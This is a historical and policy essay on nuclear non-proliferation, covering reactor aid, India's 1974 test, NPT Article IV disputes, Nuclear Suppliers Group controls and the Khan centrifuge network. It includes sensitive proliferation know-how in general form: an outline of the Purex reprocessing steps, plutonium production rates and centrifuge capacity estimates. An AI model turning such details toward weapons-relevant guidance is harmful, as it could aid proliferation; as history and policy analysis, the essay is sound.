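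The early agreements covered mainly research reactors. Under the standard terms, the United States leased a partner up to 6 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a quarter of a significant quantity, in uranium enriched to no more than 20 percent. It also offered to pay half the cost of a reactor, up to $350,000. The Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago opened a school for foreign nuclear engineers.

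The 20 percent limit did not last because operators wanted more powerful research reactors, which were easier to design with more highly enriched fuel. The United States eventually exported more than 25 tons of highly enriched uranium to about 30 countries, and the Soviet Union exported more than 11 tons. Even if all the American material had been only 20 percent uranium-235, it would have contained about 200 significant quantities.

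India, Israel, South Africa, Pakistan, Iran, Argentina and Brazil all received help under the programme. The first four went on to build nuclear weapons, which is an obvious argument against the programme, but dozens of other recipients never did, and researchers still disagree about whether reactor aid made proliferation more likely.

### What became public at Geneva

In August 1955 the United Nations held a two-week conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy. The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha presided. The American delegation flew in a small working research reactor, and visitors could look down into it through the shielding water. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War presented work that had been secret until a few months before.

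Reprocessing was part of this work. In volume 9 of the published proceedings, which covers reactor technology and "chemical processing", chemists from Oak Ridge describe how to recover uranium and plutonium from spent fuel with the solvent tributyl phosphate. This is the basis of the Purex process, which is still the standard method. A plant dissolves the fuel in nitric acid and mixes the solution with the solvent, diluted in a liquid like kerosene. Uranium and plutonium move into the solvent, and most of the radioactive waste stays in the acid. The operators then change the plutonium chemically so that it moves into a new water-based solution while the uranium stays in the solvent. Delegates to a second Geneva conference, in 1958, presented enough further work on spent fuel to fill a separate volume.

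Anyone could buy the proceedings. A competent chemist could learn from them which solvent to use, the sequence of steps and much of the underlying data, which had taken the American programme years to work out. Running a highly radioactive plant by remote control also required experience that the proceedings could not provide, but a government that already had trained people could gain it with a small pilot plant.

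The United States set enrichment apart from other nuclear technology early on by keeping the working details of its diffusion plants secret. It did not restrict reprocessing in the same way. Engineers at the time expected uranium to be scarce and assumed that a mature nuclear industry would run on recovered plutonium, so reprocessing looked like a normal part of generating electricity. Withholding it would have looked like withholding nuclear power itself.

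Later suppliers could refuse to sell reprocessing plants and components, but they could not make the published chemistry secret again.

### India's "peaceful" explosion

India used this open knowledge. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply a 40-megawatt research reactor for Trombay, near Bombay, as development aid. The reactor ran on natural uranium and heavy water. The United States sold India about 21 tons of the heavy water, which is why the reactor's name, CIRUS, includes "US". The reactor started up in 1960.

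A reactor of this type makes roughly a gram of plutonium for every megawatt-day of heat. Running at full power for 250 days a year, CIRUS could therefore make about 10 kilograms, slightly more than one significant quantity. Its fuel spent less time in the reactor than fuel in a power station does, which made the plutonium well suited to weapons.

Canada and the United States relied on India's promise to use the reactor and its products only for peaceful purposes, and on a similar promise about the heavy water. The IAEA did not yet exist when the three governments made these arrangements, and neither contract gave inspectors access to the reactor.

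In 1958 the Indian government approved a reprocessing plant at Trombay, which opened in 1964. It used the Purex process, and an American firm, Vitro International, had worked on the design. Indian engineers built and ran the plant, and many of their colleagues had trained at American laboratories. India had no obligation to let anyone inspect it. India now had a reactor that made suitable plutonium and a plant that could extract it.

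On 18 May 1974 Indian scientists exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. The government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion, useful for mining and moving earth. That idea seemed more plausible in 1974 than it does now. The United States had spent years studying whether nuclear explosions could dig harbours and release natural gas, and the Soviet Union was still using them in industrial projects. Article V of the NPT promised non-nuclear states the benefits of peaceful explosions, though the nuclear-weapon states would carry them out.

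India argued that its contracts required peaceful purposes but did not define them or mention explosions. It had refused to join the NPT, which it considered unequal, so the treaty's stricter wording did not bind it. Under Article II, members without nuclear weapons give up "other nuclear explosive devices" as well as weapons, because the negotiators knew that nobody could tell a device for digging from a bomb.

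Canada and the United States could reply that India had known how they interpreted the promises. The American government told India in 1970 that it would regard a peaceful explosion using plutonium from CIRUS as a breach. Pierre Trudeau, the Canadian prime minister, wrote to Indira Gandhi in similar terms in 1971. Gandhi answered that the two countries should not reinterpret their agreement for a hypothetical case. Canada had put its disagreement on record, but it could enforce its view only by ending its aid before India had done anything. Raja Ramanna, who had led the Indian project, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb and that the test had not been all that peaceful.

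Canada suspended nuclear cooperation within days, but the American reaction was milder. US officials at first denied that American heavy water had been involved, then conceded in 1976 that it very probably had. Asterisk reports that the CIA had once expected only one new nuclear power between 1966 and 1976, but a year after the test it listed ten candidates. The exporting states began to organise common restrictions, which for the first time singled out enrichment and reprocessing.

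The Indian case supports those restrictions, but other precautions might have mattered as much. Regular inspection of CIRUS and its spent fuel would have made a secret diversion harder, and an explicit ban on explosions would have removed India's main excuse. Refusing to help with reprocessing would probably have delayed India for some years without stopping it, because the chemistry was published and India had good scientists. Supplying a reactor that needed foreign enriched fuel would also have made a difference, since India could refuel CIRUS without a foreign enrichment plant and so had little to lose when suppliers cut it off.

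### What Article IV protects

The NPT had been in force for four years when India tested a nuclear device. American and Soviet negotiators had drafted it in the 1960s, when President Kennedy was warning that 15 to 25 countries might soon be able to make nuclear weapons. Industrial countries without nuclear weapons, such as West Germany, Japan and Italy, feared that the treaty would leave their civilian industries permanently behind. Article IV was one of the concessions made to win their agreement.

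The first paragraph of Article IV provides that nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of all parties "to develop research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes". They must exercise it "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II". The parties promise in the second paragraph to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses. Neither paragraph mentions enrichment or reprocessing.

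The United States has generally denied that Article IV creates a right to enrich. Wendy Sherman, its chief negotiator with Iran, told a Senate committee in 2013 that the article did not mention enrichment. Britain made a fuller argument in May 2026, at the conference where NPT members review the treaty. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Main Committee III* (2026), the British delegate said that the treaty gives no "standalone right" to enrichment or reprocessing. She argued that the right in Article IV depends on compliance with Articles I and II, so no state is automatically entitled to sensitive technologies.

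Iran replied at the same meeting that the treaty sets no numerical limit on enrichment, so enriching to 60 percent is not in itself illegal, and that the right to peaceful use is unconditional. Russia partly agrees. Its delegate said in *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov* that the treaty restricts neither the development of the fuel cycle nor the level of enrichment. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 100 mostly developing countries, declared in 2006 that others must respect each state's decisions about its fuel cycle, and named Iran.

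These governments are partly answering different questions. Iran's remark about numerical limits concerns whether the treaty forbids a state to enrich, while Britain's remark about entitlement concerns whether the treaty obliges anyone to help it, so both could be right.

In Article I, the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to help any other state make nuclear weapons. This gives them good grounds for refusing to sell an enrichment plant to a government they suspect of wanting weapons, but weaker grounds for refusing everyone, because a sale to a government with no interest in weapons would not obviously count as helping to make them.

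Under Article II, non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear explosives, or to seek help in making them. A state breaks this promise if it uses a centrifuge plant to make a bomb, so whether a plant violates the article depends largely on evidence of its purpose. In 1968 William Foster, the American official who presented the treaty to the Senate, testified that enrichment for a peaceful programme would not violate Article II if the plant was under safeguards. His testimony counts against the claim that the treaty prohibits enrichment, but it is consistent with the narrower American position that the treaty confers no specific right to it.

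Article III requires safeguards in states without nuclear weapons and allows exporters to supply equipment for producing or processing bomb-usable material only if safeguards apply. Supporters of a right to enrich argue that the drafters would hardly have set conditions for selling such equipment if they thought the treaty prohibited such sales. The article also provides that safeguards should not hamper a country's economic or technological development, a provision that Cameroon asked the 2026 conference to repeat. However, a government that hides material from inspectors weakens its claim that the activity is peaceful, though it can still argue that Article IV makes the right conditional on Articles I and II without mentioning Article III.

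The treaty sets no ceiling on enrichment, as Iran argues, but Article IV does name two conditions, contrary to Iran's claim that there are none. *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (United Nations, 2026) reports the American delegate's statement that Iran had enriched uranium to levels with no civilian purpose. This is the more serious legal challenge, because high enrichment without a plausible civilian use is evidence about purpose, even without a treaty limit.

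The UN Security Council can also impose obligations beyond those in the treaty, and in 2006 it ordered Iran to suspend enrichment. The 2015 nuclear deal lifted that order without settling whether Iran had a right to enrich. Britain, France and Germany triggered the order's return in September 2025, a step that Iran, Russia and China consider invalid.

In Article IV, states promise to cooperate in "the fullest possible exchange", but the word "possible" gives suppliers considerable discretion. The article does not oblige any particular company or government to sell a particular machine. Suppliers have therefore been able to withhold enrichment technology without claiming that their customers may not develop their own. The phrase "without discrimination" makes this position harder to defend. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have all enriched uranium as non-nuclear members of the treaty, with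 American acceptance, and governments that suppliers turn away can fairly ask what legal rule separates them from these three.

### The 2026 Review Conference

Members had a chance to settle some of this at the NPT review conference in New York in April and May 2026. The conference works by consensus, so a single objector can block an agreed document, and the previous two conferences, in 2015 and 2022, both ended without one.

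Britain asked that the final document reflect its reading of Article IV, while Cameroon wanted nearly the opposite. According to the United Nations transcript, Cameroon's delegate proposed that states justify under the treaty any measure limiting the right to peaceful use and submit it to regular review. He also wanted a statement that no arrangement outside the treaty may reduce the rights of non-nuclear states, which would have called the exporters' private rules into question. China called for removing "excessive and unreasonable restrictions".

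Canada objected to the draft's passage on eliminating "undue constraints" on nuclear trade, arguing that export controls help states carry out the treaty and make peaceful trade possible. Norway and Japan took a similar view. Everyone in this exchange supported peaceful nuclear energy in general terms, but they disagreed about whether the supplier alone or the treaty's members together should decide when a restriction is excessive.

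The conference broke down over Iran instead. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, cut the draft from 13 pages to eight over five versions and dropped one contested subject after another. The last serious obstacle was a sentence saying that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the United States insisted on keeping a passage that faulted Iran. Iran rejected the passage and objected that the president had removed an earlier condemnation of the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

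The disputed sentence restated for one country what Article II already requires of every non-nuclear member, and did not mention enrichment. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) prints the full paragraph, the rest of which expressed concern about violations of safeguards and called for a prompt return to compliance. Even if Iran had accepted the paragraph, it would not have settled whether a state in good standing may enrich, or whether anyone must help it. Viet never put the draft to the conference, because he saw there was no agreement and did not want to single out a state for blocking it.

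The 2010 review conference was the most recent to agree on a final document. Its members, including the United States and Iran, promised to respect each country's choices about peaceful nuclear energy and its "fuel cycle policies". Iran can cite this as acceptance of enrichment, and a supplier can reply that declining to sell a plant is also a national choice. The next conference is due in 2031.

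## Supplier controls on enrichment and reprocessing

In the early 1970s, an exporter achieved little by refusing to sell an enrichment or reprocessing plant, because the customer could ask another exporter. The United States no longer dominated the reactor market, and by 1976 it supplied less than half of exported reactors. French and West German companies competed with it, and some were also willing to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants.

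A committee under the Swiss academic Claude Zangger had already compiled a list of items that exporters belonging to the NPT would sell only under IAEA safeguards. The list covered equipment but not technology (the designs and know-how for building a plant). France had refused to sign the NPT and took no part in the committee, so the other exporters worried that it would sell the same items without safeguards.

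### The London talks

After India's 1974 nuclear test, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted to his Canadian counterpart that American safeguards had been "lousy". He then chose to call a small, discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear countries instead of a large public conference, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). Officials from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan first met in London in April 1975.

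France agreed to attend only after months of secret talks. French diplomats feared joining a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and West Germany would not come without France. Kissinger persuaded the French by promising that the group would decide by consensus, keep its meetings confidential and leave existing contracts alone. Consensus gave every member a veto. Because existing contracts were exempt, new rules would not apply to the reprocessing plants that France had already agreed to sell, so the United States had to oppose those sales one at a time.

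The hardest argument in London was over "full-scope" safeguards. Canada wanted suppliers to sell only to countries that put all their nuclear facilities under IAEA inspection. France objected that this would impose the NPT's obligations on countries that, like France, had not joined the treaty. The United States at first favoured full-scope safeguards but would not risk losing France over them. The suppliers settled for safeguards on what they sold and on the material it produced, which left a customer's own plants uninspected.

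The members completed their guidelines in November 1975. George Vest, the American official who managed the talks, told Kissinger that the guidelines closed many loopholes in earlier agreements but could not stop a country from developing sensitive technologies on its own.

### What "restraint" required

By 1977 the group had grown to 15 members. They gave the guidelines to the IAEA for publication in January 1978, partly to calm suspicions of a secret cartel. In their covering letters, most of the governments said they wanted to remove safeguards "from the field of commercial competition". If every exporter demanded the same safeguards, none could win a contract by accepting weaker ones.

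The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines* (1978) sets strict rules on safeguards but loose ones on sensitive technologies. Suppliers "should exercise restraint" in transferring them, but the guidelines do not define restraint or name any country that should be refused. A supplier that decides to sell an enrichment or reprocessing plant should encourage the buyer to share ownership with the supplier or with other countries.

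If a sale goes ahead, more precise conditions apply. The buyer of an enrichment plant must agree not to enrich above 20 percent without the supplier's consent, but this limit is weak because most of the enrichment work for a bomb is done below 20 percent. A stronger rule covers copies of imported plants. If a country buys a centrifuge plant and later builds another, suppliers will presume for at least 20 years that the second uses the imported technology, and the country must place it under safeguards too.

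The guidelines exempt technical information that is already public, including much of the reprocessing chemistry published at Geneva. They also left out "dual-use" goods, ordinary industrial equipment that a nuclear plant can also use. Buyers for Pakistan's centrifuge programme soon took advantage of this omission.

Any change needed unanimous consent. The Soviet Union, Poland, Czechoslovakia and East Germany wrote to the IAEA in favour of full-scope safeguards, but France and West Germany continued to oppose them. The group stopped meeting in 1978 and resumed only after the Gulf War of 1990–91 exposed Iraq's secret programme. In 1992 it adopted full-scope safeguards and a dual-use list.

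### South Korea

President Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea. His government then arranged to buy a small reprocessing plant, which Korean officials called a training laboratory, from the French company Saint-Gobain. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) describes how the Korean ambassador argued that the plant was too small to matter. Robert Ingersoll, Kissinger's deputy, told him that it could separate 20 kilograms of plutonium, or two and a half significant quantities, in a year of uninterrupted work. The ambassador conceded that the point was "devastating".

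The United States had several kinds of leverage over South Korea, which depended on American troops for its defence and on American credit for its second power reactor, Kori-2. Congressional committees had warned that they would probably not approve the $249 million in credits unless Seoul cancelled the French plant, according to a memo released by the National Security Archive. South Korea also accepted that it could not reprocess fuel from American-supplied reactors without American consent. Canada, which was negotiating its own reactor sale, had already pressed Park to ratify the NPT, which he did in April 1975. Canada then asked for an assurance that Seoul would not build the reprocessing plant, as The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) recounts.

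France put up little resistance to cancelling the sale. Bertrand Goldschmidt, its representative on the IAEA's board, said that reprocessing sales made little money and that France would not object if South Korea compensated Saint-Gobain. Seoul ended the deal in January 1976, before France had delivered the plant. Kissinger and the Canadian foreign minister agreed they had struck a "knockout blow", according to the History News Network's *Canada, France, U.S. Cooperated to Halt Seoul's Nuclear Ambitions*.

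That was an exaggeration. A CIA report discussed in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* dates the suspension of the weapons programme to December 1976, almost a year later, and some activity continued after that. Two of Kissinger's staff had warned him in 1975 that South Korea's reasons for wanting a bomb would remain even if the sale did not go through. Choi and Lee (2024) argue in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* that Park was willing to give up the plant before January 1976 but delayed to see what he could get for it. They point to President Ford's assurance that American troops and tactical nuclear weapons would stay in South Korea. If they are right, the threats worked partly because the United States also offered protection.

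### Pakistan, Brazil and Taiwan

Pakistan ordered a much larger French plant, able to reprocess about 100 tonnes of spent fuel a year, although it had only one small power reactor. The IAEA's board approved safeguards for it in 1976. Kissinger offered Pakistan attack aircraft if it gave up the plant and warned that it could lose American aid if it did not. Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto refused, and the United States cut off economic aid in 1977. France had announced in December 1976 that it would sell no more reprocessing plants, but said it would honour this contract.

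In 1978 France proposed redesigning the plant to produce plutonium mixed with uranium, which is less directly usable in a bomb. Pakistan rejected the change, and France withdrew. By then the French company had handed over most of the drawings. Pakistan continued reprocessing on a smaller scale at a laboratory near Islamabad, and had already begun to build centrifuges with designs taken from Europe. The cancellation delayed Pakistan's plutonium programme but did not prevent the country from building a bomb, at first with enriched uranium.

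The largest sale was West Germany's June 1975 agreement to supply Brazil, which had not joined the NPT, with up to eight power reactors, an enrichment plant and a pilot reprocessing plant. Brazil wanted its own enrichment partly because the United States had stopped accepting new orders for enriched uranium in 1974, when its plants had no spare capacity. Ford's officials concentrated on strengthening the safeguards. President Carter tried to stop the enrichment and reprocessing parts of the deal, sending Vice President Walter Mondale to Bonn in January 1977. West Germany refused to break the contract, but in June it promised not to export any more reprocessing plants.

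Brazil received much less than it had ordered. Only one of the eight reactors, Angra 2, has been completed, and it did not start until 2000. The enrichment plant used an untried German method that pushes uranium gas through curved nozzles and consumes a lot of electricity. Brazil abandoned it after building a small demonstration unit, and never built the reprocessing plant. Cost and debt did more to shrink the deal than American pressure. From the late 1970s Brazil's armed forces developed centrifuges in a separate programme without safeguards, and in 1987 the government announced that it could enrich uranium.

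Taiwan already had a Canadian research reactor similar to CIRUS when it tried to buy reprocessing equipment in Europe. The United States persuaded it to abandon a West German purchase in 1973, but Taiwan obtained components elsewhere and built a small laboratory. In September 1976, under renewed pressure, its government promised not to reprocess. The following month Ford publicly welcomed the decisions of both Korea and Taiwan in his *Statement on Nuclear Policy* (1976). In 1977 the United States also had Taiwan dismantle the laboratory. Taiwanese scientists later resumed secret work. In 1988, after a senior scientist defected to the United States, Washington made Taiwan shut down the reactor as well.

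The United States could threaten to withhold both security support and reactor fuel from South Korea and Taiwan. It had much less to withhold from Brazil, and Pakistan considered a bomb worth the loss of American aid. The suppliers' guidelines may have made it easier for France and West Germany to renounce later sales, but they gave the United States no power to cancel earlier sales.

### Ford and Carter's example

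The United States was asking other countries to give up reprocessing while its own industry prepared to begin it. A full-sized commercial plant was under construction at Barnwell, South Carolina. In September 1976, presidential candidate Jimmy Carter promised to stop it until it was needed and safe, and to let it run only under multinational control, according to a history published by PBS.

Ford, his opponent, announced five days before the election that the United States would no longer treat reprocessing as "a necessary and inevitable step" in the fuel cycle and would delay it until the risks of proliferation were under control. He asked every country to avoid exporting sensitive technologies for at least three years, and offered fuel supplies to customers that did without these technologies. In a briefing preserved by the Ford Library, an official said that this brought domestic policy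 into line with foreign policy for the first time.

After winning the election, Carter went further. In April 1977 he deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely, refused federal money for Barnwell and postponed the breeder reactor, a design that makes more plutonium than it consumes. His *Nuclear Power Policy Statement on Decisions Reached Following a Review* (1977) also continued an embargo on exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. But it promised to expand American enrichment, because countries that gave up plutonium would need more uranium fuel. Carter was therefore asking other countries to follow his example on reprocessing while the United States expanded enrichment, the other sensitive technology.

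President Reagan lifted the deferral in 1981, but no company completed a commercial plant. Keeny, who had been a senior arms control official under Carter, argues in *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)* that events had proved Carter right. Demand for uranium grew more slowly than engineers had expected, and new fuel remained cheaper than recovered plutonium. The decision was therefore economically sound, but the United States gave up little of commercial value, so the sacrifice meant to persuade other countries was smaller than it sounded.

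### Why Europe and Japan continued

Britain, France, West Germany and Japan continued reprocessing. They had less coal and uranium than the United States, and the 1973 oil crisis had made them anxious about imported energy. They saw plutonium from spent fuel as a partly domestic source of energy, especially for the breeder reactors they were developing. West German and Japanese power companies also had to show what they would do with their spent fuel, and they usually did so by signing reprocessing contracts.

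By 1977 these countries had also invested heavily. According to a 1978 United Nations review, France's La Hague plant was then the only one in the world reprocessing fuel from light-water reactors commercially. Eurodif, a French-led enrichment plant, began production in February 1978. The French and British reprocessing plants would have fewer competitors if American companies stayed out of reprocessing. Both were soon selling their services to Japan.

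Allies had another reason for doubt because the United States was asking them to rely on imported enriched uranium only three years after it had stopped taking orders. In February 1977 the Japanese prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, indicated that he might ask Carter for a stable supply, as NZPA-Reuter's *Japanese may ask U.S. for stable uranium flow* reported.

Japan was the first test of how far Carter would push an ally. It had just finished a French-designed reprocessing plant at Tokai, north of Tokyo, and most of the spent fuel the plant would process was of American origin. Under the two countries' 1968 agreement, Japan could not reprocess this fuel until the United States agreed that safeguards could work at the plant. Carter's officials at first wanted Japan to change the plant's process so that it never produced pure plutonium. Japan replied that rebuilding the plant would take years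 and cost a great deal.

In September 1977, the two governments agreed that Japan could process up to 99 tonnes of American-origin fuel over two years, using the original process. If the fuel contained the usual 1 percent of plutonium, it held about 120 significant quantities. Japan agreed to postpone a plant for converting the plutonium into oxide powder, delay the commercial use of plutonium in ordinary reactors, and study the alternative process. The United States extended the arrangement several times, and in 1988 it gave Japan advance consent to reprocess for 30 years.

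Japan also sent spent fuel to Europe. In 1978, a U.S. House subcommittee examined shipments to La Hague, in France, because these too needed American approval. The administration usually gave it, because a refusal would have left Japanese reactors with nowhere to put their spent fuel and started a quarrel with France.

Carter had also proposed an International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, a technical study of whether the world could have nuclear power with less access to bomb material. It ran from October 1977 to February 1980. Experts from more than 40 countries, divided into eight working groups, examined fuel supply, enrichment, reprocessing, breeders, waste and alternative fuel cycles. The American organisers hoped that a shared study would make other governments more doubtful about plutonium.

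The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation gave only limited support to the American case against reprocessing. The participants agreed that proliferation was a serious risk and supported better safeguards, international storage of plutonium and more reliable fuel supplies. But they found no fuel cycle that would remove the risk by technical means, and concluded that a government's decision to build weapons was mainly political. France, Britain and Japan could therefore continue reprocessing without contradicting the study. The findings were not binding, but the two-year inquiry let the United States and its allies postpone their dispute.

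Carter's policy influenced other suppliers' exports more than their domestic reprocessing. France and West Germany stopped offering new reprocessing plants to other countries but continued to reprocess their own fuel. Carter was only partly responsible for the change in exports, since France announced its decision the month before he took office.

### The 1978 Act and the exemption for India

Congress passed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act in March 1978. It required countries without nuclear weapons to accept full-scope safeguards before they could receive major American nuclear exports, a rule that the London group had failed to adopt. The Act also required the president to renegotiate existing cooperation agreements on stricter terms. This was largely what customers had feared in 1976, when Ford warned that they were worried about "arbitrary new controls" imposed long after they had signed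 contracts.

India was the clearest case. The United States had agreed in 1963 to supply fuel for two American reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay, but India refused to open all its other facilities to inspection, as the new law required. Carter approved a further shipment in 1980 against the advice of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but the supply then ended, and France took over in 1982. Because of the new law, the United States lost a customer, while India kept its reactors running and its other facilities closed to inspectors.

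The suppliers removed most such alternatives when they adopted full-scope safeguards in 1992. India could now import little nuclear fuel or equipment, and its reactors sometimes ran below capacity for lack of uranium. In 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to change this. India would separate its civilian and military facilities, put 14 of its 22 reactors under safeguards, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and not sell sensitive technologies to countries that lacked them.

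The Nuclear Suppliers Group needed consensus to exempt India from its rule. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that asked for conditions, including an automatic end to trade if India tested another bomb. In September 2008, after strong American pressure, the group approved the exemption without that condition. Members could sell India reactors and fuel for inspected facilities, but were still called on to show restraint in supplying sensitive technologies.

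Supporters of India's exemption from the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules argued that inspectors would see more of India's programme and that India had a good record of not exporting sensitive technologies. Critics replied that imported fuel would free India's own uranium for weapons, and that a country could now get the benefits of the NPT without joining it. Inspection of the 14 reactors was a gain, but it did not limit what India made in the other eight or at its military plants. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it, but China sold it more reactors, claiming that they were covered by an agreement from before China joined the group in 2004.

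### The 2011 criteria

In 2011, after years of negotiation, the group kept its call for restraint and added a list of criteria. The Turkish research centre EDAM (2012) reproduces the new text, under which suppliers should not authorise a sale of enrichment or reprocessing technology unless the recipient meets at least all the listed criteria. The recipient must:

- belong to the NPT and comply with it fully;
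- have no unresolved breach of safeguards before the IAEA's board;
- follow the group's guidelines and report to the UN Security Council on its own export controls;
- promise the supplier peaceful use, permanent safeguards and control over resale;
- protect the plant to an agreed standard;
- accept international rules on nuclear safety.

The buying country must also have an Additional Protocol in force or, in the meantime, a regional inspection arrangement that the IAEA has approved. This alternative suits Brazil and Argentina, which inspect each other's facilities and have not accepted the protocol. For enrichment, suppliers should prefer "black box" sales, in which the buyer operates sealed machines without learning how to make them.

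The first criterion excludes India, whose government complained that the group was taking back part of what it had granted in 2008. A country that meets every criterion still has no right to buy, because suppliers may consider any other factor they think relevant.

### The charge of discrimination

South Korea had objected to the Americans about selective denial in 1975. Its acting foreign minister, Lho Shing-yong, pointed out that Japan was doing the same thing even though, unlike South Korea, it had not ratified the NPT. Japan had also bought a much larger plant from France. Korean officials asked why Washington was singling them out and what right it had to exclude them from a legitimate part of the nuclear business.

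According to Burr, the American officials answered that Japan had made its plans years earlier, when reprocessing looked more promising, and that it had a much larger nuclear programme. They also said Japan was in a different strategic position. As Ambassador Richard Sneider put it, Japan "was not on the DMZ", the armed border with North Korea.

Under the first answer, countries that moved first keep an advantage, which is what latecomers object to. The second is a better argument for a smaller Korean plant than for no plant. The third is stronger, because a plutonium plant on the Korean peninsula could have alarmed North Korea, China and Japan whatever its owner intended. But it depends on a judgement about a particular country, so it could not easily become a general rule. Another official, Myron Kratzer, said that the problem was having a plutonium plant in South Korea at all, however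 good the inspection, an objection that, if applied consistently, would have required Japan to close its plant at Tokai.

The Americans were nevertheless right about South Korea. Park had a weapons programme, which his officials falsely denied. South Korea would still have satisfied a rule based on treaty membership and inspections, since it had ratified the NPT and offered to admit both IAEA and American inspectors. Equal treatment would have meant either allowing Park his plant or stopping Japan, which had given much less cause for suspicion.

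Suppliers also reply that refusing a country a sensitive plant does not deny it nuclear electricity. Ford promised to seek no commercial advantage from the controls, and American diplomats offered Seoul talks on a shared regional reprocessing plant. But the suppliers' motives were mixed. Kissinger's advisers expected France to oppose the spread of enrichment partly because new plants would undercut French investments. Italy, a member of the suppliers' group, accepted the 1978 guidelines with a written reservation that they could not limit its rights under Article IV.

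The 2011 criteria partly address the complaint because customers can now see what they must do to be considered. But the criteria include no equivalent requirements for countries that already have the technology, and the exemption for India makes them harder to defend as a reward for good conduct. South Korean governments have kept asking for the advance consent to reprocess that Japan received in 1988.

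## Centrifuge programmes outside the suppliers' control

When the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on criteria for selling enrichment technology in 2011, Pakistan, Iran and North Korea already had centrifuges that no member of the group had agreed to sell them. All three countries used designs derived from Urenco's. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had set up that company to enrich uranium for reactors.

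### From Urenco to Pakistan

The United States tried to restrict centrifuges before they were very useful. In 1954 it stopped a company in occupied Germany from selling some to Brazil, although those machines would have needed many years to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, according to the National Security Archive (2015). Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war in the Soviet Union, helped scientists there build a much better and more reliable centrifuge. After his release in 1956, American intelligence officers persuaded him to repeat the work at the University of Virginia. In *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*, Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) trace both the later American centrifuges and Urenco's to his work there.

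Zippe patented the centrifuge design after learning from a 1957 conference how far ahead his Soviet team had been, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*. In 1960 the US government tried to make centrifuge research secret again, but the key inventors were not American, according to *Zippe's Centrifuges* (2012), a post on a nuclear secrecy blog. The new rules mainly restricted researchers in the United States, while Europeans could continue more freely.

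Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, was working on Urenco's centrifuges in the Netherlands when India tested its nuclear device in 1974. He copied blueprints, took them home and used his contacts in Europe to equip an enrichment plant, which made the uranium for Pakistan's first bomb.

Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, describes Khan's blueprints as incomplete and inaccurate plans for a complicated machine that Urenco had already abandoned. They did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials or dimensions, so Pakistani engineers had to work this out themselves. Pakistan dropped a simpler centrifuge it had been developing in favour of Khan's, which took six years to complete.

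### What Khan sold

In the late 1980s Khan began selling old Pakistani parts and blueprints to other governments. Iran received its first drawings and components in 1987. Iraq feared a trap and rejected his offer. It relied instead on disaffected German engineers, who helped it test a modified Urenco centrifuge just before the Gulf War began in January 1991. Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's president when Khan's network collapsed, later wrote that Khan had also sent North Korea nearly two dozen complete centrifuges.

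The fullest record concerns Libya, which opened its programme to inspectors after renouncing it in December 2003. Khan first offered Libya centrifuge technology in 1984, but Libyan officials declined because they lacked the people and industry to use it. Another foreign expert was already helping them develop their own centrifuge. He left in 1992 without producing a working machine, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008). By then Libya had also gone back to Khan. The table shows what it received. P-1 and P-2 are the older and newer Pakistani centrifuge types.

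| Date | Designs | Parts | Whole machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1991 | Some P-1 drawings | Some P-1 components | None |
| 1997 | – | Components for 200 P-1s | 20 P-1s |
| 2000 | – | – | 2 P-2s |
| 2001–02 | Documents on making a nuclear weapon | A workshop for making more parts | – |
| From December 2002 | – | Many P-2 components, but no rotating parts | None |

Libya had ordered 10,000 P-2s. At about 5 SWU a year each, a common estimate for the type, they could have produced enough material for about nine bombs a year. But Libya had only one P-1 working by October 2000. It started assembling three small cascades and packed them up in 2002 before finishing any. It never enriched uranium. The Los Angeles Times (2004) reported that the weapon documents were old Chinese designs, and the IAEA found no sign that Libya had begun working from them.

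The 1992 UN embargo on Libya left much of the equipment from the 1991 order in storage in Dubai, where Iranian scientists later saw it and received some of it.

Khan's network bought parts from companies in many countries and shipped them through intermediaries. The IAEA named 13 countries whose companies or other bodies had made or shipped equipment for Libya. Eight of them, including Germany, Japan and Switzerland, belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2003. A rule against selling enrichment plants did not cover these orders because no single exporter was selling a plant.

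American and British intelligence agencies found the network by infiltrating it. They knew by 2000 that Khan was supplying Libya, Montgomery writes, but let the trade continue until it looked dangerous. In October 2003 they had the BBC China, a German-owned ship, stopped on its way to Libya. It was carrying centrifuge parts that they had tracked from the factory. Libya renounced its weapons programme two months later. The seizure was probably not the only reason, since Libya had already opened secret talks with Britain and the United States that spring. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Musharraf pardoned him.

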